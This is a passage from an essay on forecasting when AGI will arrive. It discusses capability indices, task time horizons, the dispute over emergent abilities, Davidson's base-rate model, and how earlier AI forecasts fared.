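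GPT-6 Astra held the record at 169 until 9 November 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 raised it to 174. At 14 points a year, that step is worth

5 / 14 × 12 ≈ 4 months

of progress. Only about two months had passed since Astra, which was already above the line. The trend for earlier reasoning models gives about 168 for that date, so Fable 5.2 was about five months early, at the very edge of the range in which Epoch expected 90% of new records to fall. The gap is approximate, because Epoch has since changed its scoring method, moving scores by about a point on average. Bogaart and colleagues call the rise notable but add that it is "just one data point".

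The five-point step is far too small to meet AI Impacts' standard. A jump worth ten years of progress would take 140 points, and the record rose by only 48 from GPT-4, released in March 2023, to Fable 5.2. Comparing the step with earlier ones is more informative. From September 2024 to June 2026, each new record beat the last by about two points on average, so a gain of five is large, though o1 gained six.

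The trend itself may also have changed. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI's own work on AI research probably explains most of the acceleration. Outsiders can't check this properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

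If the index is now rising by 28 points a year, a five-point gain should take about two months, which is how long it took. By that measure, Fable 5.2 was not early. As with the Great Eastern, the size of the lead depends on which trend line one uses for comparison.

### How long a task AI can finish

METR measures progress in a more concrete unit, the time a task takes a person. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, its researchers timed skilled people on software tasks and gave the same tasks to models. A model's time horizon is how long people take on tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and the longest horizon of any model had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

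The doubling has since sped up. In January 2026 the best measured horizon was about five hours, and Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted about 24 hours by the end of the year. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called this forecast much too conservative because Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours. She did not take the 12-hour estimate literally, since its statistical range ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Opus 4.6 could do nearly all of METR's tasks, and few long ones were left to distinguish between strong models. METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks in its revised set and estimated the rest.

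In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues introduced much longer tasks and more open-ended ones in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the doubling time on METR's original chart as four months and reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially.

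This agrees well with Epoch's index. When Epoch launched it, a five-point gain corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. Fourteen points a year would then mean 2.8 doublings a year, or one every 4.3 months. Linear growth in the index therefore corresponds to exponential growth in the time horizon, so people who disagree about whether AI progress is linear or exponential may be looking at the same progress in different units.

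Some doublings of the time horizon are also harder than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were only slightly harder for AI than tasks that take them 2 minutes. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Part of the early growth in time horizons may have looked more impressive than it was.

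All these measures lean towards work that a computer can check. Epoch AI found that progress on several of them clearly accelerated after 2024, but warned that harder-to-check tasks may not have sped up as much. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that six models were given tasks from Epoch's own work and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, even though two of them were at the top of Epoch's index.

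Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes the sharpest criticism. OpenAI and Google have measured the length of tasks that AI completes in their own research. At an 80% success rate, time horizons extrapolated from Epoch's index are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant gap would matter little for predicting the shape of progress, because both curves would rise at the same pace. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolation did. AGI has to handle messy work, so this is a good reason not to predict its date from METR's chart.

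### Tasks that fell all at once

Progress on a single task can be much more sudden. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests whether models can break into simulated company networks. Its hardest network had no deliberately planted way in, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, from July 2026, never took it over. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, the institute's December 2026 report, found that both newer models did so in every run they completed. The conditions were favorable, with no active defenders, no safeguards on the models and some extra access at the start because of a setup error. Still, the change from never to always took a rise of only about 8 points on Epoch's index, from 161 to 169, or seven months of progress at the usual rate.

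A more detailed measure of hacking ability makes progress look less abrupt. In June 2026, Epoch's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* put Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected organisations, about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting software flaws. Its practical advantage at finding flaws was unclear.

Epoch's S-shaped curve explains much of this. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems in four tiers. According to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on the hardest tier, and Claude Fable 5, released about six months later, scored 88%. Their index scores are 150 and 162.5, respectively. A curve through 10% and 88% at those points has a *k* of about 0.33 and reaches 50% at an index of 156.5. It predicts 67% for GPT-5.5, which has an index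 score of 159 and actually got about 75%. On this curve, a model needs 13 more index points to go from 10% to 90%. The record index score rises that much in about eleven months, so steady progress on the index can look like a sudden jump on this test.

Progress on unsolved problems looks even more sudden, because a partial proof doesn't count as a solution. In November 2026 researchers used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Genewein and colleagues list several other results from the same year, including a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum computers, and a proof that solutions to a forced version of the Navier-Stokes equations for fluids can break down in finite time. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 took 30 hours to write out the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a form that a computer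 can check. In 2024 mathematicians had begun a project to do the same, which they expected to take years.

These results are strong evidence of what AI can do, but only weak evidence that its underlying ability jumped. Nobody had a graph of progress on the Riemann hypothesis, so the proof could not depart from a trend. Companies also announce the problems their models solve and rarely list the ones the models failed to solve. A mathematician who improved steadily would produce the same pattern, with no visible result on a given problem until they solved it.

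How suddenly AGI arrives depends on whether the tasks it must perform become feasible at about the same time. If their difficulties were spread evenly over 100 points of the index, AI improving at 14 points a year would take about seven years to master them all. The share it could do would rise gradually, even if it mastered each task abruptly. If the difficulties all lay within 10 points, AI would master the tasks in under nine months. Many tasks might cluster like this if they all required the same missing ability, such as learning continuously on the job. ARC-AGI-3 suggests this can happen on a small scale, since better memory improved OpenAI's results across many different games at once.

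### The dispute over "emergent" abilities

Researchers were already arguing about sudden success when the best models were far weaker. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extending the smaller models' results. The paper collected dozens of examples. GPT-3's accuracy on simple arithmetic was close to zero in the smaller versions and began to climb steeply at 13 billion parameters.

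Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the suddenness often comes from the scoring. LeCun's arithmetic about tokens applies here too: if a model gets each step right with probability *p*, an answer of *n* steps is entirely right with probability *p*ⁿ. Halving the error rate again and again then has very different effects on short and long answers:

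| Error rate per step | All of 10 steps right | All of 50 steps right |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 60% | 8% |
| 2.5% | 78% | 28% |
| 1.25% | 88% | 53% |
| 0.625% | 94% | 73% |

They tested this on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they gave partial credit for getting some of the digits right, performance improved smoothly with model size. When they used a larger set of questions, they found that even the small models did better than chance. They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two scoring methods, neither of which gives partial credit. In image-recognition networks, they made abilities seem to emerge just by choosing a harsh enough scoring method.

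This explains the cause convincingly, but "mirage" is too strong a word for the effect. Someone who needs a sum wants the right answer, and one false step invalidates a proof. Breaking into a network also takes a long chain of successes, although models can retry a failed step, so *p*ⁿ exaggerates the difficulty. All-or-nothing scoring is therefore often the right way to measure a model's usefulness. Wei and colleagues had already noted that such scores can hide gradual improvement, and that models often assigned a higher probability to the right answer well before they began to give it.

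Later work found some sharp changes that the scoring does not explain. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compared models by their pretraining loss, which measures how badly they predict text. On several tests, performance stayed at chance until the loss fell below a threshold, after which performance began to rise. This happened even when the scoring gave partial credit, and the threshold was about the same for models of different sizes.

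Even a real threshold can have gradual causes. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a tiny transformer to add numbers as on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. It first memorised its training examples and failed on new ones, then rather suddenly began to get the new ones right. The researchers examined the network's internal workings and found that it had been building a general method for some time before its answers to new examples improved. But they could track the method's growth only because they had already worked out what the method was, much as Fermi's team knew what to plot.

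Forecasters need a warning sign for larger models that works before anyone understands the mechanism. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found one by giving weak models extra training on a task they could not yet do. The training made the ability appear in smaller models than usual, and using more examples made it appear in even smaller ones. In the best cases, the researchers could use this pattern to predict whether models trained with up to four times as much computing would have the ability without the extra training. The computing used in the largest training runs grows about fourfold a year, so the method gives at most about a year's notice, and only for abilities that somebody has thought to test.

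## Base rates: turning past projects into a probability

A forecaster can also ignore what AI systems can do and consider only how long people have been trying to build AGI and how long comparable projects took. Tom Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021) is the fullest attempt at this. Davidson, then a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, the year AI began as a field. Once a year, this person hears how many people work on AI, how much computing power they use, and that nobody has built AGI yet. He asked what probability this person should give to AGI arriving by the end of 2036.

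Davidson defined AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money. This is a higher standard than the median human used by Genewein and colleagues, and neither OpenAI nor Nvidia showed in September 2026 that a model had met it. AI researchers have therefore now failed for 70 years to build AGI as Davidson defined it.

### Laplace's rule

If forecasters knew the yearly chance of success, the rest would be easy arithmetic. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out what to do when they don't. Suppose a person knows nothing about the universe except that the sun has risen on each of the past *N* days. Laplace assumed that the chance of a sunrise is the same every day, and that before the first day every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The chance that the sun rises tomorrow is then

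(N + 1) / (N + 2)

The person would get the same answer by adding one imaginary sunrise and one imaginary failure to the record and taking the fraction of sunrises.

With AGI, the event that keeps happening is failure. After the 64 failed years from 1956 to 2020, the chance of another failed year is 65/66. The chance of failing every year until the end of 2036 is

65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81 ≈ 80%

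which leaves a 20% chance of AGI. That doesn't look mad, but the same rule gives mad answers for the early years. It puts the chance of AGI in the first year of research at 50%, and within ten years at 91%. Nobody who knows anything about research would give such an ambitious project even odds of finishing in twelve months. The answer also depends on the units. Counting in months raises the chance of success in the first ten years from 91% to 99%, and counting in two-year blocks lowers it to 83%, though nothing about AI has changed.

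People often use Laplace's rule without knowing it when they say that something that has lasted a number of years will probably last about as many more. Davidson's counterexample is a building that went up a month ago. Nobody expects it to come down in another month, because most buildings last much longer.

### A lower starting chance

Davidson's repair is to replace the 50% with a first-trial probability, the chance of success in the first year of serious effort, before anyone has failed. Call it 1/X. The forecaster now starts with one imaginary success in *X* attempts, where Laplace had one in two. After *n* real failures the record shows one success in *X* + *n* attempts, so the chance of success next year is

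1 / (X + n)

To get the chance of failing *m* more years in a row, multiply the yearly chances of failure. Nearly everything cancels:

(X + n − 1)/(X + n) × (X + n)/(X + n + 1) × … = (X + n − 1)/(X + n + m − 1)

Subtracting this from 1 gives the chance of success within *m* years:

m / (X + n + m − 1)

Laplace's rule is the case where *X* is 2. If *X* is 300, the chance of AGI in the ten years after 70 failures is

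10 / (300 + 70 + 10 − 1) = 10 / 379 ≈ 2.6%

and if *X* is 100, it is 10/179, or about 5.6%.

| First-trial probability | Chance in the first ten years | Chance in the next ten, after 70 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 91% | 12% |
| 1/50 | 17% | 7.8% |
| 1/100 | 9.2% | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 3.2% | 2.6% |
| 1/1,000 | 1.0% | 0.9% |

Seventy years without AGI should greatly lower an optimist's forecast but barely change a sceptic's. Someone who starts with a 1/1,000 chance of AGI in the first year gives it an even chance of taking more than 999 years, so 70 years without it are no surprise. The failures alone can't justify a figure below 1% for the next decade, though people often cite decades of broken promises to argue that AGI must be far off. Anyone who gets that low by this method must have thought from the start that AGI would take about a thousand years.

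Davidson also varied how quickly failures lower the estimated chance of success. Starting with half an imaginary success instead of a whole one, and half as many imaginary failures, makes each real failure count double. A century of failure then cuts an annual chance of 1/100 to 1/300, rather than the 1/200 that a whole success would give. He thinks anything between half a success and a whole one is reasonable. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 3.6% with half a success and only slightly higher, 4.2%, with a whole one.

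The starting date matters little for a similar reason, unless the forecaster is an optimist. Davidson mostly uses 1956, but he also tries 2000, roughly when a billion dollars could first buy as much computing power as he thinks a human brain has. One could also start in 5000 BC, arguing that people have wanted machines to do their work since then. If every year counts equally, this gives a 0.2% chance of AGI by 2036. Because technology now changes far more in a year than it did in the Bronze Age, Davidson also weights each year by population, economic growth or technological progress. The seven thousand years before 1956 then count as only about 140 to 220 modern ones, and the forecast for 2036 rises to between 1% and 7%.

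### Where 1/300 comes from

The whole exercise now depends on *X*, which Davidson estimates from four reference classes.

| Reference class | First-trial probability |
|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious field is trying to build | At least 1/3,000; cautiously 1/300; optimistically 1/50 |
| Transformative technologies that researchers were still trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, perhaps below 1/300 |
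| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 |

Davidson gives most weight to ambitious technologies that a serious field is trying to build. He lists eleven that succeeded, after a median of 75 years. A first-trial probability of 1/50 would give such a project an even chance of success within about 50 years, and 1/300 would give it a 25% chance within a century. He leans towards the lower figure partly because a list of successes leaves out the fields that failed, a hindsight problem that also affects the stories about the Wrights and Fermi.

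The technologies still unbuilt in 2020 are a check on this optimism. Davidson supposes that researchers were working on ten that would transform the world, and he expects fewer than 0.5 of them, on average, to arrive over a decade. If each had a high first-trial probability, the same method would predict many more. A commenter on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, the forum post that announced the work, named some candidates: mind reading, fully immersive virtual reality, and medicine that extends life faster than people age.

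Davidson derives a limit from technologies that transformed work and society. He assumes that history contains two developments comparable to AGI, and that the chance of such a development in a given year rises with the amount of technological progress that year. Two cases are a very small sample, and he acknowledges that the right number may be zero.

The conjectures have the best data. AI Impacts found that a notable unsolved conjecture had about one chance in 170 of being settled in the next year. Davidson trusts this class least, because proving a theorem is not much like building AGI. His formula would have given the Riemann hypothesis, which had stood for 166 years at the end of 2025, one chance in 336 of being settled in 2026. AI then proved it, along with other well-known conjectures. Several proofs from the same new source are too many to put down to luck, so the old rate, which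 AI Impacts measured from the work of human mathematicians, no longer applies. If AI is now speeding up AI research too, as METR found at Anthropic, then the record of research by humans alone is a poor guide to AGI for the same reason.

Davidson calls all four of his arguments "fairly weak". He settles on a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100, and on 1/300 if he has to pick one number.

### Counting effort instead of years

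AI research involved a handful of people in 1960 and is a large industry now, so Davidson tries counting researcher-years instead of calendar years. Each trial is a 1% increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI so far. He uses percentages because he is unsure even of the order of magnitude of the effort AGI needs, and because economists find that a field usually has to keep adding researchers just to keep improving at the same rate.

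He assumes that 1/300 a year is right for a field that grows at an ordinary pace, which he takes to be 4.3% a year, the average for American research since 1930. The number of AI papers had been growing by about 11% a year. At that rate the total effort builds up

ln(1.11) / ln(1.043) ≈ 2.5

times as fast, so each calendar year of AI research counts as about two and a half ordinary ones. The 70 failed years become 175, and the next ten become 25:

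25 / (300 + 175 + 25 − 1) ≈ 5%

That is about double the answer from calendar years, rather than two and a half times as high, because the past failures also count for more.

Defining trials by computing power raises the probability again. Each trial is now a 1% increase in the most computing anyone has used to develop a single AI system. To convert these trials into years of research in an ordinary field, Davidson uses the 44-fold gain in efficiency that Hernandez and Brown measured over seven years, or about five and a half doublings. He estimates that total research effort doubled about once in that time, so he treats one doubling of research as worth about five doublings of computing power. An ordinary field takes 16.5 years to double its total effort, so each doubling of computing power is worth about 3.3 years of its research.

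In 2021 Davidson had to guess how much companies would spend on their largest training run by 2036. A guess of $100 million gave a 7% chance of AGI by then, and $100 billion gave 13%. The computing used in the largest runs has since grown about fourfold a year, which is two doublings. By his method, the growth from 1956 to 2020 was worth about 194 ordinary years, and the six years since then another 40. If the pace held for ten more years, they would count as 66:

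66 / (300 + 234 + 66 − 1) ≈ 11%

This estimate is four times the one based on calendar years, but it assumes a millionfold increase in computing, which companies may not be able to afford.

Davidson also bases some estimates on biology. One assumes an even chance of AGI by the time a training run uses as much computation as a human brain performs in 30 years, which he puts at 10²⁴ operations. GPT-3 had used about a third of that in 2020, and larger models passed it within a few years. Another assumes an even chance by 10⁴¹ operations, his colleague Ajeya Cotra's estimate for the brains of all our ancestors since the first animals with neurons. The second estimate gives a higher chance of AGI by 2036, about 17% against 12%, despite its much larger threshold. This is because it starts counting failures later, at the computation a brain performs in two weeks, so hardly any had built up by 2020.

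### The results for 2036 and 2100

| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High | High, with a late start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

These are Davidson's 2021 estimates of the chance of AGI by the end of 2036. For his central estimate, he gives each way of counting a weight of 30% and leaves 10% for the possibility that AGI can't be built. He then adjusts the weights for the failures so far, because decades without AGI count against versions of the model that made early success likely. For example, a forecaster who gave equal weight in 1956 to first-trial probabilities of 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1,000 should have shifted those weights to about 7%, 36% and 56% by 2020.

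Davidson's combined estimate is an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 (range 1% to 18%) and a 20% chance by 2100 (range 5% to 35%). Robin Hanson, who reviewed the work before publication, opens his *Review of "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2020) by complaining about mathematical papers that scatter their key assumptions throughout the text. The first-trial probability matters far more than Davidson's other assumptions. He chose it by judgement, and it could plausibly be ten times higher or lower.

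### Three objections

The chance of building AGI changes from year to year, because researchers build on earlier work. Nobody could have built it in 1957, whatever they tried. In a comment on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a visual guide to the report, one reader called the model useless because AI has no clear-cut first trial, and because we could learn nothing about later trials from the odds of the first.

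Davidson agrees that a constant chance is unrealistic but argues that this assumption hardly affects the answer. He tries versions in which AGI needs several independent parts, each with its own first-trial probability, and keeps the chance of AGI within the first century at 25%. The chance by 2036 rises from 4.2% to 5.4% with two parts and to 6.9% with a hundred. It rises because early success is almost impossible in these versions, so more of the 25% falls in later decades.

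The reply is fair as far as it goes, since a factor of less than two is small beside the uncertainty about *X*. But it works only for someone who has no idea how many parts are still missing. Under Laplace's generous rule, one missing part has a 20% chance of arriving by 2036. Three independent missing parts have a chance of

0.2³ = 0.8%

of all arriving by then. People who list the things AI still can't do are often making this argument without the arithmetic. It fails if the gaps are related, as the effect of better memory on ARC-AGI-3 suggests some are.

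Critics also object that the reference classes are few and hand-picked. Davidson concedes most of this. He says that a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more in either direction. A factor of three gives calendar-year forecasts for the next decade ranging from 1% to 5.6%. His reviewers suggested other classes, such as hard business problems, or ancient ambitions like immortality, turning lead into gold cheaply and flying to the Moon. Of those ambitions, only flying to the Moon has been achieved. The model still requires choosing a class, but it makes the choice visible and shows that quite different classes lead to forecasts within a few percentage points of each other.

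The most damaging objection is that relying only on "no success yet" ignores what people know about partial progress. Physicists have pursued fusion power for about as long as others have pursued AGI, so with the same first-trial probability the formula gives fusion the same 2.6% chance in the next decade, whatever progress either field has made. In early 1939, five years after Szilard applied for his patent, it would have given the nuclear chain reaction a 3% chance within ten years. The estimate would have been no higher in March, after the experiments that changed Fermi's mind.

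Davidson left this evidence out on purpose because people disagree about how close AI is to AGI, and he wanted a starting point that didn't depend on the answer. He also says nobody should use the model to estimate the release date of the next iPhone after Apple has announced it, or to forecast the number of transistors on a chip, which has followed a steady trend for decades.

### What the model is good for in 2026

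When Davidson wrote, he thought the missing evidence would mostly lower the odds of AGI in the next few years. AI systems could not run a company, write a novel or do scientific research, and he doubted they would learn to soon. He therefore made a second forecast for readers who were sure that AGI would not arrive before the end of 2025. This forecast, the closest in the report to one for today, lowers the chance of AGI by 2036 from 8% to 4.6%.

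Direct evidence, such as AI's recent proofs, now suggests that AGI will arrive sooner than the base rates imply, so 4.6% is not a complete forecast. Even before those proofs, Epoch AI, which rated Davidson's model the best of its kind, found that models based on reference classes put AGI later than models based on how AI works.

As a starting point, though, the base rate still shows how strong the direct evidence has to be. A 4.6% chance of AGI by 2036 means odds of about 21 to 1 against. To make the odds even, the evidence of the past few years must be about 21 times as likely if AGI arrives by 2036 as if it doesn't. Someone who expects AI to keep excelling at work a computer can check, and to stay poor at other work, would not be very surprised by AI's recent proofs in either case. If that person thinks the evidence is only five times as likely when AGI is near, the chance rises to about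 19%. Someone who thinks it is a hundred times as likely should end up at about 83%. Both start from the same base rate, so they disagree only about how to interpret AI's recent record.

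## Forecasts of AGI and superintelligence, and how earlier ones fared

Forecasters who depart from the base rate are mostly judging how fast AI is progressing, and people have made such judgements since the 1950s. Some early forecasts were wildly optimistic, though fewer than critics suggest, and many recent ones have underestimated the pace of progress. This record doesn't support the argument critics often make, that forecasts have always been too optimistic and so today's must be too.

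### The pioneers

In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, said that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would write music that critics admired. The chess prediction took forty years to come true. His most quoted prediction, from 1960, was that within twenty years machines would be capable of "doing any work that a man can do".

Simon wrongly predicted that machines would be technically capable of any work by 1980, but Muehlhauser (2016), who tracked down the original texts while studying AI timelines for Open Philanthropy, found the forecast less extreme in context. Simon was working out which jobs people would keep, and he expected them to go on operating earth-moving machinery, solving some kinds of problem and serving customers face to face. He was relying on comparative advantage, the principle that people keep the jobs where machines have the smallest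 lead, even if machines could do everything. The jobs he left to people therefore don't soften his claim about what machines would be able to do.

Muehlhauser has a stronger case about Marvin Minsky, another founder. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky denied saying it. The same article called Alan Turing "Ronald" and claimed that a robot named Shakey could roam the Moon for months, though the robot could barely travel down a straight corridor. However, Minsky had written in 1967 that the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved" within a generation, which was also too early.

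The mathematician I. J. Good repeatedly changed his forecast for machine intelligence. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, give or take a factor of 1½, which meant between 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he guessed 1978 for a machine that could improve its own design. By 1970 his central estimate for an "ultraintelligent" machine was 1994, 16 years later than his 1962 guess, with a margin of ten years either way.

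Other experts were more cautious. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected computers to reach adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50. The largest group was right, since computers had not reached that level by 2022. John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name, said in 1977 that reaching that level might take five to 500 years. He thought it needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first.

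Muehlhauser concludes that hype about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that the early failures made researchers careful. The 1980s boom was mainly about expert systems, programs that imitated a specialist's decisions in one narrow area. AI researchers introduced the phrase "AI winter" in 1984 to warn against promising too much. The forecasts Muehlhauser examined include only three individual predictions of human-level AI from 1971 to 1992, all based on the growth of computing power.

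Forecasts based on computing power have held up better than the pioneers' guesses. Since 1999, Kurzweil has predicted human-level AI by 2029. Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, wrote in a 1993 paper for NASA that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030 (discussed in Fisher and Severini). Neither deadline has passed. But nobody can calculate a useful error rate from such cases. About 70% of the 65 forecasts in Muehlhauser's collection came from the first AI scientists, one close circle of futurists, or a single series of interviews. Most early researchers never published a date, and the sceptics among them may have had less reason to do so.

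The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an early sceptic, did better than the rest. In 1965 he argued that the methods of the time, which relied on hand-written rules, would fail at much of what people do without rules. Muehlhauser expected the argument to be poor but decided it was largely right, for roughly the right reasons. Dreyfus's criticism of particular methods is more informative than pointing out that earlier forecasts failed.

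### Forecasts that proved too slow

In the past two years, most errors have been in the other direction, with progress coming sooner than forecast. In December 2024, AI Impacts asked more than 1,000 AI researchers when AI would solve an open mathematical problem as difficult as the Millennium Prize problems. The median answer was about 2054 (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, in November 2026, about 28 years earlier.

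A year before the proof, the median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. Spread evenly over 15 years, that is

1 − 0.4^(1/15) ≈ 6%

a year. One event with a 6% chance doesn't discredit a panel, but the panel made similar errors elsewhere. In Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected AI to solve 33% of a set of hard programming problems by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did so soon after the survey closed.

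Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, did no better. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion in July. In spring 2026 the panel also forecast how long a software task AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives medians of 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters. Todd notes that most forecasters expected about three hours, which a model released in April had already reached.

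Todd made the same mistake despite being more bullish than most. He forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and it reached 94% by September. He gives two reasons. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the recent acceleration would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread low scores. If results follow an S-curve, the natural measure of distance is the change in

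ln(p / (1 − p))

where *p* is the share of problems solved. Going from 2% to 4% is then a step of 0.71, nearly as large as the step from 10% to 20%, which is 0.81. Going from 10% to 12% is a step of only 0.20. A model that has just doubled its score from 2% to 4% is therefore improving much faster than the two extra points suggest.

Heads of AI companies were the main group that expected too much. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an unsigned website that collects the most publicized predictions, counts one success among the five it has settled. The failures include Elon Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and a forecast by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI would soon write 90% of code. Five forecasts chosen for their publicity are a poor sample, and the site counts a prediction that comes true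 a year late as a miss. Todd's rule of thumb is that what these executives promise in six months takes six to 18 months. A delay of up to a year, though serious for a product launch, would be a small error in a forecast of when AGI arrives.

These recent forecasters underestimated AI's test scores and revenue a year or two ahead, whereas Simon overestimated its general ability decades ahead. Todd and most others correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. The recent surprises are therefore a good reason to expect high scores on the next test, but a weaker reason to expect AI to do everything else sooner.

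### Why early data fit two curves

Todd's difficulty in early 2025 was a small version of the dispute between Kurzweil and Theodore Modis, a physicist who has spent decades fitting S-curves to technology and business. Kurzweil thinks new technologies replace the ones that flatten out, so overall progress stays exponential. Modis thinks overall progress follows an S-curve too, because nothing grows exponentially forever.

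Early data cannot settle this. Let *E* be a quantity growing exponentially. An S-curve that starts out the same but has a ceiling *L* follows

y = E / (1 + E/L)

and a little algebra shows that it falls short of the exponential by a fraction *y*/*L*. At 1% of the ceiling, the S-curve is 1% below the exponential, which is too little to notice in most data. At 10% of the ceiling it is 10% below, which could pass for one bad year. If the quantity was doubling every year at first, it then needs only about three more years to reach half the ceiling, by which time its growth rate has halved.

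The same formula shows why early data don't reveal the ceiling. When the quantity is at 1, a curve that levels off at 100 and one that levels off at 1,000 differ by less than 1%. Modis had this problem when he fitted an S-curve to the spread of the internet and got a ceiling of 72% of the population. Growth slowed, as he predicted, but it continued past his ceiling, and by 2025 about 74% of the world's people and more than 90% of Americans were online.

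Epoch's index of AI capabilities resembles Kurzweil's picture on a small scale. It keeps rising because Epoch adds harder tests as models master the old ones. But writing a harder test is easier than finding a better technology. AI progress sped up in 2024 and perhaps again in late 2025, so there is no sign of a slowdown yet, though on an S-curve one wouldn't appear until quite late.

### The AI Futures Project changes its mind

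The best-documented recent forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, a small research group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI. In April 2025, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described month by month how AI might automate its own research and become superintelligent by the end of 2027. The group chose 2027 as the single most likely year, though many readers took it as the central forecast. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that Kokotajlo's median, the date by which he saw a 50% chance, slipped to 2028 while they were writing. His colleagues' medians were even later.

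Kokotajlo's dates have since moved in both directions.

| When he made the forecast | Milestone | His median |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | AI research begins to accelerate explosively | 2027 |
| April 2025 | The same | 2028 |
| January 2026 | AI can replace a company's programmers | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | The same | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | AI can replace a company's AI researchers | End of 2028 |
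| November 2026 | The same | 2027 |

The dates grew later during 2025 because AI progressed more slowly than in the scenario. In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. The scenario ends 33 months after publication, and

33 / 0.65 ≈ 51 months

would put its ending in mid-2029. Others drew similar conclusions. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had thought that AI might manage eight-hour tasks half the time by August 2025. Progress that year was about 50% faster than the historical rate, but there was no such leap.

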